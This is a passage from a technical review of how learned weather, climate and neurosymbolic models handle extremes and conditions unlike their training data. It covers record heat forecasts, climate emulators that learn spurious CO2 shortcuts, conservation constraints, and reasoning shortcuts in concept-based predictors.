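A lower average score is better, and honest forecasts score best. The average includes days without a record, so always predicting a record would not improve it.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the observed records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's. When London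 broke its record in July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 physics-based forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the learned models assigned a substantial probability to such heat.

Much of the physics ensemble's error was statistical. Its forecasts were too similar to one another, especially on the warm side, and weather services routinely correct such faults. Wessel and colleagues used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to fit a simple correction for each place, which adjusted the ensemble's mean for bias and season and rescaled its spread. The corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of records entirely, about as few as WeatherNext 2, and its Brier score improved by 14%, which closed a little over half the gap. But it now forecast nearly 40% more records than occurred, whereas WeatherNext 2's count was within about 3%. Operational corrections are usually more elaborate, so the remaining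 gap may be smaller in practice.

### Disagreement over what the weather was

These results depend on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analyses, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When the team used ERA5 as the truth instead, the two learned models lost most of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours. For 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics ensemble when judged against ERA5, but was the worst model tested when judged against the operational analyses. A learned model picks up the errors in the analysis or reanalysis it trains on as well as the physics.

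Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check, although both datasets also draw on them. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. Both kinds of model missed many more of these records than in the main test, with 50–52% above every forecast from the learned ensembles and 62–63% above every forecast from the physics ensemble. The ranking for heat therefore looks sound, but both kinds of ensemble still often underestimate records at a single location.

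*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to cold and wind, using four learned ensembles and records from 1979 to 2021. Three of the four scored better than the physics ensemble on heat, cold and wind records at every lead time from two to ten days. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, did so on heat and cold but scored worse on wind.

The team then moved the threshold beyond the old record, in steps scaled to the year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extremes. The learned models' advantage for heat two days ahead grew from 18–34% at the record itself to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. However, only 28 cases in the year were that hot, and the gain came mostly from fewer false alarms, because the physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were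 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. The team used ERA5 both to define the records and to check the forecasts, which may have put the physics ensemble at a disadvantage, although the heat advantage beyond the record largely persisted with the operational analyses.

For cold, all four learned models also did better than the physics ensemble on the extremes that did occur, and WeatherNext 2's error on them was about half the ensemble's. The results for wind were less consistent. When forecasting wind two standard deviations beyond the record ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 predicted these extremes five times too often and scored about 5% worse than the physics ensemble.

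Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier comparison of single forecasts for 2020. For heat and cold records, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against ECMWF's analyses. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets. The claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond local records has therefore not held up for temperature, but the evidence that they are weaker on wind records is stronger.

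### Storms missing from the training data

A local record is only a limited test of extrapolation. A temperature of 40 °C was new for London, but a global model's training data includes many such temperatures from other places. To test how a network handles an event unlike any it was trained on, researchers have to control its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of FourCastNet, another learned model. One version used all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Another used the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, on a wind-speed scale that runs from 1 to 5. Further versions lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers tested all the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

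All versions were about equally accurate on global weather. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The versions trained without strong cyclones in one ocean could still forecast them there, because they had learned from storms elsewhere. This is the clearest evidence of a limit on extrapolation. The versions differed only in their training data, so the tendency of mean forecasts to soften extremes cannot explain the difference between them. As with KataGo and its loops, good average performance did not reveal the failure.

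In April 2024, a storm over Dubai dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Fuxi predicted the storm at the right time and place, but with less than 33 millimetres of rain. The GraphCast and AIFS forecasts show that a learned model can predict more rain for an area than its training data contains.

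In the Dubai study, Sun and colleagues attribute GraphCast and AIFS's success in forecasting the storm to the training data, which contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. They did not retrain the models without the similar storms, which would have required too much computation, so their evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately.

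### Better cyclone tracks, weak winds

Newer models are trained on data that includes strong cyclones, and they forecast storm paths very well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) evaluated probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the actual path a higher probability than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78%.

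Both learned models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics ensemble's average stayed within 10% of the operational analyses. ERA5 is a likely source of this error, because its coarse grid also produces cyclone winds that are too weak. Developers had fine-tuned both models on the sharper operational analyses, yet their storm strengths stayed closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove the cause.

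The models still learned that stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, although nobody had built this physical relationship into them. The rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analyses. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so it never directly rewarded getting wind and pressure right together.

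People can use relationships like this to inspect a forecast. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates 25 physical quantities, such as how fast winds concentrate moisture in a region, and compares them with ERA5 during extreme events. For one cyclone, two forecasts had errors within 10% of each other on each of 15 ordinary measures, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points out of 100.

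Better training data may correct the weak winds without any equations being added to the network. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones trains on atmospheric analyses and a dedicated cyclone database. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the model's track forecasts are as accurate as those the best global models issue more than a day later, and its intensity forecasts are better than those of specialized physics-based models with far finer grids. WeatherNext Cyclones has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it.

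### Weather with no precedent anywhere

The tests of probabilistic models on heat, cold and wind records mainly cover one year, 2022. For wind, they include few cases far beyond the old record, and Van Velthoven and colleagues used a grid too coarse to show gusts or local peaks. Neither they nor Wessel and colleagues tested models on record rainfall.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns weather that exceeds anything of its kind in the global training data. The cyclone experiment suggests that learned models will fail on such weather, but it tested FourCastNet, an older model that makes single forecasts. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the models. They say their own results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation. Until someone runs such a test on the newer ensembles, a weather service has good reason to keep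 a physics-based model running alongside them, as Zhang and colleagues advise.

Physics-based models could also supply the missing examples. Climate simulations can generate many physically plausible extremes that have never occurred, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding them to the training data. Meanwhile, other developers are starting to build models that forecast directly from observations rather than from a physics-based analysis.

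## Climate simulation: equations inside the model and limits on its output

A weather service finds out within days whether a forecast was right. Climate scientists predict how averages and extremes will change over decades, under conditions nobody has measured, so they have to judge a model before they can check its predictions. Some developers build the equations of motion into a learned model to make it more reliable under those conditions. Others leave the equations out and limit the model's output, for example by requiring that the total amount of air stay constant.

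### Why climate is harder than weather

A climate simulation reuses its own output as input many more times than a weather forecast does. A model with six-hour steps takes 40 steps to simulate ten days and 1,460 to simulate a year. If each step made the air a thousandth of a degree too warm and nothing corrected the error, the model would be about 1.5 degrees too warm after a year. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many learned weather models drift away from a realistic climate or become unstable after several months. Developers still mostly train climate models on forecasts of a few days at most, and reducing the error in those forecasts does not guarantee a more accurate climate simulation.

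The historical record is also poor training data. It contains only one history, in which carbon dioxide (CO₂), other pollutants and sea temperatures changed together, so a network trained on it cannot easily tell their effects apart. Beucler and colleagues therefore propose, as minimum requirements for learned climate models, that people be able to change each influence on the climate separately and that developers test the model in conditions unlike its training data.

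### NeuralGCM and ACE2

A conventional climate model solves the same kind of equations as a physics-based weather model. It uses hand-written approximations for anything smaller than a grid box, such as most clouds. NeuralGCM, developed at Google Research, keeps the equations and replaces the approximations with a neural network.

1. The model starts from the temperature, humidity and wind in every grid box. The boxes are about 300 kilometres wide at the equator.
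2. A solver uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how the large-scale winds change and where they carry heat and moisture.
3. The network takes the same state, together with the incoming sunlight and the conditions at the surface, and outputs the further change caused by processes too small for the grid.
4. The model adds the two changes together and begins the next step from the result.

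During training, the model simulates between six hours and five days of weather, and the loss measures how far its output differs from the ERA5 reanalysis. Because software can differentiate through both the solver and the network, training can correct errors that appear only after the two have interacted for many steps.

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has no solver. Like GraphCast, it uses a single network to predict the next state of the atmosphere, in steps of six hours. It divides the atmosphere into eight layers of boxes about 110 kilometres wide. Researchers call such a model an emulator. A version that imitates SHiELD, a physics-based model, runs about 130 times as fast as SHiELD. ACE2 still contains some built-in knowledge, because fixed code adjusts its output at every step to keep the total mass of dry air constant and the global water budget balanced. Its developers added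 these hard constraints when they began running simulations of about a century.

### The intercomparison project and warmer seas

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test for learned climate models, organized by the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Six groups submitted eight models. Each was trained on ERA5 data up to 2014, then had to simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The last ten years served as the test period. The organizers did not allow CO₂ as an input because it rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date and learn when particular events happened.

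Most of the models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than the physics-based model GFDL-CM4 did, although this comparison favours the learned models because they were trained on ERA5. They also responded realistically to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They differed much more on long-term warming, and most of all when the organizers made the sea 2 or 4 °C warmer everywhere.

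| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to uniformly warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (solver and network) | close to ERA5 | land warms more than the sea, as in GFDL-CM4 |
| DLESyM (fully learned) | close to ERA5 | land warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen (fully learned) | close to ERA5 | general warming, without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 (fully learned) | too weak | sea air warms too little, and land cools |

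Nobody knows the true response to such a change, but physical theory and physics-based models both indicate that the land should warm more than the sea, so cooling over land is implausible. NeuralGCM's result is what one would hope for from built-in equations, because its solver carries heat from the sea to the land at any temperature.

DLESyM's result shows that a model without equations can do the same, though its method of filling in missing data may have contributed. Its developers fill in the missing sea temperatures over land by interpolating between the coasts, and they applied the extra warming to these values too, so the network also received warmer values over the continents. cBottle and MD-1.5 instead filled the land with a constant that stayed the same when the sea warmed. The fill values cannot be the whole explanation, because ArchesWeather also used a constant and still warmed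 the land, while ACE2.1 used no fill values and cooled it. Henn and colleagues conclude that the architecture must matter as well. NeuralGCM was the only hybrid design in the test, in two versions that share the same solver, so the comparison cannot show how much of its success came from the equations.

### Land warming when CO₂ stays fixed

In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) examined whether the models reproduced past warming for physically sensible reasons. In ERA5, the air over land warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014. Physics-based models mostly simulated warming of between 0.63 and 1.06 K (the 5th and 95th percentiles). For the learned models, the same range was −0.28 to 1.18 K. Excluding MD-1.5, which cooled slightly, narrowed it to 0.26 to 1.24 K, still wider than the range for physics-based models. Every NeuralGCM simulation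 stayed close to ERA5.

ACE2-ERA5, an earlier version of ACE2 that does receive CO₂ as an input, reproduced the warming over land when given the observed CO₂ and sea temperatures. When the researchers repeated the 37 simulations with the same sea temperatures but held CO₂ at its average over the training years, the land warming disappeared.

In physics-based models, most of the land warming remains when only the sea changes. Land warms by an average of 0.90 K with all influences included, and by 0.60 K when greenhouse gases and other influences stay at pre-industrial levels. A warmer sea heats and moistens the air above it, and winds carry that air over land. The physics-based experiment differs slightly from the one it is compared with, because it also fixes pollutants other than CO₂. This strengthens the contrast, since the physics-based models kept two thirds of the warming with more of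 their inputs held fixed.

ACE2-ERA5 had evidently learned to link land temperature to CO₂ and neglect the sea. ACE2.1, which never received CO₂, did not learn the physical route instead, and its land warmed only very weakly. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried to discourage reliance on any single input by hiding up to 20 of the 44 inputs at random during training. For 2015–2024, this reduced the error in the global warming trend from −0.28 to −0.18 K per decade, still a considerable underestimate.

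### Right answers for the wrong reason

ACE2-ERA5 would have passed a check against the historical record alone, and it might describe the recent past well. Its fault matters when CO₂ and sea temperature no longer move together. For example, a government might consider cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight while CO₂ keeps rising. The sea would cool and the land should cool with it, but a model that bases its land temperature on CO₂ would probably predict that the land keeps warming.

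cBottle, a diffusion model from NVIDIA, failed in another way. High above the equator, the wind blows from the east for about a year, then from the west, and then switches back. cBottle reproduced this cycle almost perfectly from 1980 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5. From 2015, the first year outside its training data, the correlation was −0.1. cBottle generates each snapshot from the sea temperatures and the date, without using the previous state of the atmosphere, so it has no means of carrying a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues infer that the network had memorized which stratospheric winds went with which pattern of sea temperatures. NeuralGCM did not produce a regular cycle either, despite its equations, possibly because models with few layers in the stratosphere cannot represent the process.

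A third kind of error is harder to notice because the model's output matches observations in every year. CO₂ and changes in ozone have cooled the stratosphere, and most of the AIMIP models reproduce this cooling even though they receive neither as an input. They have probably learned the correlation between a warmer sea and a colder stratosphere over the past few decades, but the warmer sea did not cause the cooling.

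An overseer needs a different test for each of these errors. Holding one input fixed can expose a shortcut like ACE2-ERA5's, and keeping some years out of the training data can expose memorization. Finding a missing cause requires knowledge of physics, because somebody has to notice that nothing in the inputs could have produced the result. The first test takes little computing time with a fast emulator, but Baxter and colleagues needed to know what physics-based models do when CO₂ stays fixed before they could interpret its result.

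Physics-based models also have errors. The upper air of the tropics warms almost twice as much in these models as in ERA5. Researchers have linked this to clouds and rising moist air, which the models represent with hand-written approximations. The original NeuralGCM, which replaces those approximations with a learned component, matched ERA5 better, but versions trained under the AIMIP rules warmed the upper air more, much like the physics-based models. Both kinds of model also underestimated the change in summer winds over Europe. On one measure of that change, the ERA5 value was higher than in every simulation.

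The record is also uncertain. ERA5 shows the lower atmosphere over tropical oceans drying until the 1990s, but other reanalyses do not confirm this, so a model that failed to reproduce the drying may have been right.

### Simulations that separate CO₂ from the sea

The ACE team found a more effective remedy for the CO₂ shortcut by changing the training data. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2 in global machine learned weather-climate emulators* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes SHiELD simulations in which CO₂ and sea temperature vary independently. In nine five-year simulations, the sea warmed steadily by 1 K per year while CO₂ jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter of and four times a central value. The researchers added these runs to ordinary simulations and trained a new version of ACE2 on 90 simulated years in total, fewer than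 either of its two predecessors had needed.

With CO₂ fixed at its 1979 level, the earlier emulator of SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 K by 2020. The new emulator followed SHiELD closely. In a test with the sea 4 K warmer, the new emulator's error in the pattern of warming was 0.22 K, whereas the earlier one cooled the land.

Clark and colleagues also trained versions with and without a hard constraint on the global energy budget. The constraint made no consistent difference in these two tests. When they abruptly quadrupled CO₂ in a simulation with a simple ocean, the constraint helped the versions trained without the random-CO₂ runs, but those versions still responded too fast. The versions trained with the random-CO₂ runs roughly conserved energy even without the constraint. Causal knowledge supplied through training examples therefore helped more than an exact rule about the energy budget.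 However, those examples came from SHiELD, a physics-based model, so the emulator inherits SHiELD's errors, and nobody can collect equivalent data from the real atmosphere.

### Conservation rules and bounded rainfall in weather models

Partial constraints have been more clearly useful in weather forecasting. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, trained two versions of the weather model Fuxi, one of them with fixed code after the network that corrects its output at every step. To balance the water budget, the code requires that

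total rain = total evaporation − increase in airborne water

If 100 units of water evaporate in six hours and the water in the air increases by 2, then 98 units must fall as rain. If the network predicts 104 units of rain, the code multiplies it everywhere by 98/104, or about 0.94. Similar corrections to humidity and temperature keep the mass of dry air constant and balance the energy budget.

The uncorrected version's energy budget was out of balance by around 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, although part of this cancels out over a day. Doubling CO₂ has an effect of only about 4 watts per square metre, so an error of this size matters far more in a climate simulation than in a ten-day forecast. The corrections reduced the imbalance to around 10⁹ watts, close to the limit of numerical precision. ERA5, the network's training data, does not strictly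 conserve energy, so the constrained network is more consistent in this respect.

The corrections also improved the forecasts. One or two days ahead, the uncorrected version's rainfall scores were about 20% worse than those of HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast. The corrected version's scores were only slightly worse up to the third day and about 5–7% better after that. From about the fourth day, the corrected version also forecast pressure, temperature and wind better than the uncorrected one.

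Sha and colleagues attribute the improvement in rainfall forecasts to the way networks blur their forecasts. A blurred forecast puts drizzle over places that should be dry, including deserts, which raises the global total. The code then scales down all the rain, including correctly predicted rain, and this increases the training loss. The network can avoid this increase by predicting less drizzle. The corrections did not restore the fine detail that blurring removes.

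ECMWF used a simpler constraint in its learned model AIFS. The earlier version sometimes predicted negative rain, or more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, changed the last layer of the network so that neither can happen:

total rain = max(0, x)
convective rain = total rain × a fraction between 0 and 1

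Here x is the network's unrestricted output. The new version forecast rainfall about as accurately as the old version did a day closer to the event. The new version also had more training data and other improvements, so the researchers retrained it without the limit on total rain. Without the limit, it did about as well as the old version, which shows that the limit produced most of the gain.

ECMWF had previously replaced negative values with zero after the forecast. That removes the impossible numbers but leaves the drizzle, because the network is still trained to output exactly zero in dry places and often outputs slightly more. With the limit in place during training, any negative output counts as dry. The hidden values of x were strongly negative over the Sahara and rose gradually towards zero near areas of rain. The model still predicts too few days with more than 10 millimetres of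 rain, which the limit does not address.

Owners have little reason to remove constraints like these, since they make the forecasts better and add little to the computation.

### What a conserved total leaves open

Such a conservation rule guarantees only a global total, so a model could move a month's rain from Kenya to Brazil and still satisfy it. The correction can also introduce an error, as it did in ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 coupled to a simple ocean. When researchers abruptly quadrupled CO₂, the ocean warmed slowly, as it should, but the network moved the atmosphere almost immediately towards its final, much warmer state. Water in the air increased far faster than evaporation could supply it. To balance the water budget, the code cut global rainfall by almost 1 millimetre per day, about ten times the decrease in physics-based models. Because the budget still balanced, checking it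 alone would not have revealed the error.

Conserving the totals of air, water and energy does not ensure that an emulator stays stable over long periods either. Clark and colleagues ran their improved emulator, which has these constraints, for a thousand simulated years in each of four climates. Three runs stayed stable. In the fourth, the stratosphere lost almost all its water in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 K in about eight years. The researchers have not found the main cause, though tests suggest it was neither the energy constraint nor the new training data.

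NeuralGCM also needs a rule that fixes a total. Its solver follows the equations of motion, but Baxter and colleagues had to hold the planet's average surface pressure fixed to keep the model stable in their long simulations. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above each point, so this amounts to fixing the total mass of the atmosphere.

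## Logical rules over learned concepts: right answers from wrong meanings

The rules built into weather and climate models apply to numbers that the models output, such as total rainfall, so a few lines of code can enforce them. Many safety rules apply to things that code can't identify so easily. "Stop if there is a pedestrian in the road" is simple to write, but a system can apply it only after deciding which pixels in a camera image show a pedestrian. Neurosymbolic systems use a neural network to make that decision, and the network may learn a different meaning of "pedestrian" from the one the rule's author intended.

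### From image to concepts to decision

In a neurosymbolic predictor, the network, called the concept extractor, gives each concept a probability, and fixed rules derive the answer. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network is 90% sure of a red light and 20% sure of a pedestrian, and the software treats the two as independent. The car may go only if neither is there:

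P(go) = (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08
P(stop) = 1 − 0.08 = 0.92

DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, does the same for any set of rules. It adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to a given answer under the rules. This sum is differentiable, so training can pass corrections back through the rules to the network. The training images usually come with only the right decision, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The network therefore has to infer the concepts, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian, from the decisions.

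DeepProbLog treats the rules as a hard constraint, because it still uses them after training and cannot give an answer that contradicts its own concepts. The Semantic Loss uses the rules only as a penalty during training, which makes them a soft constraint. Logic Tensor Networks, another common design, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

### The case for rules people can read

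d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argues that combining logic with learning can make AI safe through descriptions that people can verify. He proposes a repeated cycle in which developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about them, and train the result back into a smaller network. Between rounds, an expert can ask what would happen if some condition were false, and can change the rules. A rule also reaches beyond the data. Suppose a network has learned from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller, and someone extracts the rule that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. The rule holds for towers of any height.

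D'Avila Garcez concedes that extracting the rules is the main bottleneck, and may be impossible for a network as large as a language model. He would judge an extracted rule by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the network's behaviour. But a rule can match the network perfectly and still mislead people if they have misnamed one of the network's internal signals.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) add that a purely neural system can predict outcomes that violate a constraint, and that it has no built-in way to handle conditions unlike its training data. They count AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves geometry theorems, among the successes of the neurosymbolic approach, but concede that a network may learn properties other than the intended ones. They also claim that scaling up neural networks has reached its limits. Recent progress has made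 that claim much harder to defend, but the safety argument does not depend on it.

### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that follows the given rules and gives correct answers, but whose concepts mean something other than intended. The driving rule allows many such shortcuts. Considering only red lights and pedestrians, there are four possible scenes, and for each one the network can report a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither.

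| True scene | Reports that give the right decision | Reports that also work in the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither |
| Red light only | red light, pedestrian, or both | red light |
| Pedestrian only | red light, pedestrian, or both | pedestrian, or both |
| Red light and pedestrian | red light, pedestrian, or both | pedestrian, or both |

The empty scene allows one report and each of the other three allows three, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of matching reports to scenes give the right decision every time. Only one is the intended one. In another, the network reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. It would always stop when it should, but its explanation for stopping in front of a child would be a red light that wasn't there.

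The error starts to matter when the rule changes. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine reusing the network in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. Under the new rule, "stop only for pedestrians", 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 of the 27 networks are right in every scene. Another eight stop for every pedestrian but also stop needlessly at a red light. The remaining 15 drive on in at least one scene with a pedestrian. These counts are not probabilities, since training does not pick one of the 27 at random, but the stop decisions do not favour the four that work.

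Concept labels favour the intended network. If images of a lone red light are also labelled with the correct concepts, the network has only one acceptable report for that scene, and 9 of the 27 possible networks remain. Labelling a second stop scene leaves 3, and labelling the third leaves only the intended network. Labelling only two scenes can still be dangerous, because if the unlabelled scene is the lone pedestrian, one of the three remaining networks reports the pedestrian as a red light.

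The number of networks that make every decision correctly grows very fast as concepts are added. Suppose the network also reports green lights, and the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then mean stop, and 7⁷ = 823,543 networks make every decision correctly.

All these counts are for networks that can read the whole scene jointly, so the "red light" output can depend on pedestrians. A designer can prevent this by showing one detector only the traffic light and the other only the road. When the light is red and the road is empty, only the light detector can then cause the stop, so it must report a red light. The same reasoning fixes the meaning of "pedestrian", which leaves only the intended network out of the 27. If each detector is limited to one object but nobody specifies which, the two can still swap roles. To separate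 the objects in a real photograph, the designer needs either hand-drawn boxes, which are rarely available, or another learned detector, which makes its own mistakes.

### When more data helps

The count of 27 networks assumes perfect training data, with all four scenes present and every decision labelled correctly. If the scene with both a red light and a pedestrian were missing, a network could give any output for it, and 36 networks would fit the data. More images of the same four scenes cannot reduce the number below 27. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues reported in 2023 that shortcuts arise in experiments even when the dataset is large and unbiased. They also proved that different neurosymbolic designs share the same basic shortcuts, because these depend mainly on the content of the rules and very little on how the software applies them.

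Some rules do become unambiguous with more data. In a standard test, a network reads two handwritten digits, a rule adds them, and only the sum is labelled. Suppose the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the same detector reads each digit separately. The detector could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then settles 3 and 2. Addition allows this because each pair of equal digits has a different sum. The driving rule treats a red light and a pedestrian alike, so it cannot separate the two concepts in this way.

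Training on several tasks at once can also remove shortcuts, but it is easy to misjudge which tasks are enough. In the two original examples, requiring the network to predict both the sum and the product still leaves a shortcut, although Marconato and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that it leaves only the intended reading. A detector that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets both answers right, because neither depends on the order of the digits. A third task, saying whether the first digit is larger, would rule out the swap.

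### One labelled example per concept

Labelling every concept in every image takes a lot of work. The dashcam dataset BDD-OIA, often used for these tests, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, and so about two million possible combinations. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) try to use very few labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. For each concept, they average the points of a few labelled images to get a prototype, and the network assigns a new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. Training on the decisions then moves the points, but has to take into account their distances to the prototypes.

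They compared this with an ordinary network that had trained on the same labelled images before learning the task. For the digits and the coloured shapes, they also gave that network more than 150 altered copies of these images. The table shows how well DeepProbLog recovered the concepts, as an F1 score (maximum 1).

| Training | Pairs of digits | Patterns of coloured shapes | Dashcam images |
|---|---|---|---|
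| No concept labels | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Pretraining on the labelled images | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

For digits and shapes, one labelled image per concept was enough. With the shapes, most of the gain came from the labels, since pretraining did nearly as well as prototypes. Every concept needs an example, though. The score with prototypes fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one shape or colour concept had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

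The dashcam result is much weaker, even though Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images. The score doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, but the gain is smaller than the spread between training runs, and 0.16 is still far too low to trust the system's explanations. The network did merge fewer concepts into one. Prototypes work best when images of the same concept look alike, as handwritten 4s do. A dashcam image shows many things at once, and two streets with pedestrians may have little else in common.

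The 2026 overview lists four other remedies that researchers have tested on the BDD-OIA driving task, including direct concept labels, and none prevented all shortcuts. Methods that need fewer concept labels are unreliable even on easy data. One requires the network to redraw the input from its concepts, which should stop it from giving two different digits the same name. On the digit pairs, DeepProbLog still scored only 0.07 with this method. Combining it with complete labels for two of the ten digits and a term that rewards varied outputs raised the score to 0.98, but the same combination reached only 0.35 with the Semantic Loss.

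### Checking and changing the rules

An engineer can look for ambiguity before training anything. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe software that searches for a second reading of the concepts that satisfies all the rules. If it finds one, it can add a constraint that excludes it and search again. In their smallest example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules say only that the outputs for 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and that the outputs for 1 and 2 must do so too. If every output has to stand for a different digit, eight readings satisfy the rules. Fixing the output for 1 leaves two. (The paper gives four, which is the number when outputs may share a digit.)

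This check needs no images, and one alternative reading proves that the rules are ambiguous. Proving that no alternative exists is harder. Takemura and colleagues showed that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every set of rules.

After the software finds an ambiguity, someone still has to supply the missing knowledge. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a red and a green light cannot both be on. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. But a network that processes the whole scene could still satisfy it by mislabeling pedestrians only when there is no green light. Other tasks may have no rule to add. For example, the rule for adding digits is already complete, and changing it would change the task.

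How software encodes the rules may also matter. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) studies a network that learns to recognize handwritten digits without any labels for 6. Instead, it gets the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down image, and then it learns nothing about 6s. The constant output in the walking-man experiment was the same kind of shortcut.

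Takemura and Inoue write the rules as a matrix in which each logical statement corresponds to one network output, so when a rule is broken, training corrects the output responsible. They report far fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods, but they tested only variants of the handwritten-digit task. Part of the benefit may come from stronger rules. In one of their tasks, the rule for a sum of 5, as printed, requires the network to read the first image as a 2 and the second as a 3, which comes close to labelling the digits.

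### Networks that show their doubt

If developers cannot remove a shortcut, they can at least try to make it visible. An ordinary neurosymbolic predictor tends to be very confident even about concepts it has got wrong, and the formula for P(stop) helps to explain why. Suppose the network sees a lone pedestrian and cannot tell whether to call it a red light or a pedestrian. If it gives each a probability of 50%, the formula treats them as independent and computes

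P(stop) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The right decision is to stop, so training penalizes this answer. The penalty disappears only if the network becomes certain of at least one of the two concepts, which may be the wrong one.

Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears that avoids this by training five to ten concept extractors and rewarding them for finding different solutions. One extractor may call pedestrians red lights, while another calls red lights pedestrians. Each is confident enough to produce the right decision, so their average is right too. But they disagree about pedestrians and red lights while agreeing about green lights, which shows an engineer which concepts to distrust and where labels would help most. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the extractors may have found the same shortcut.

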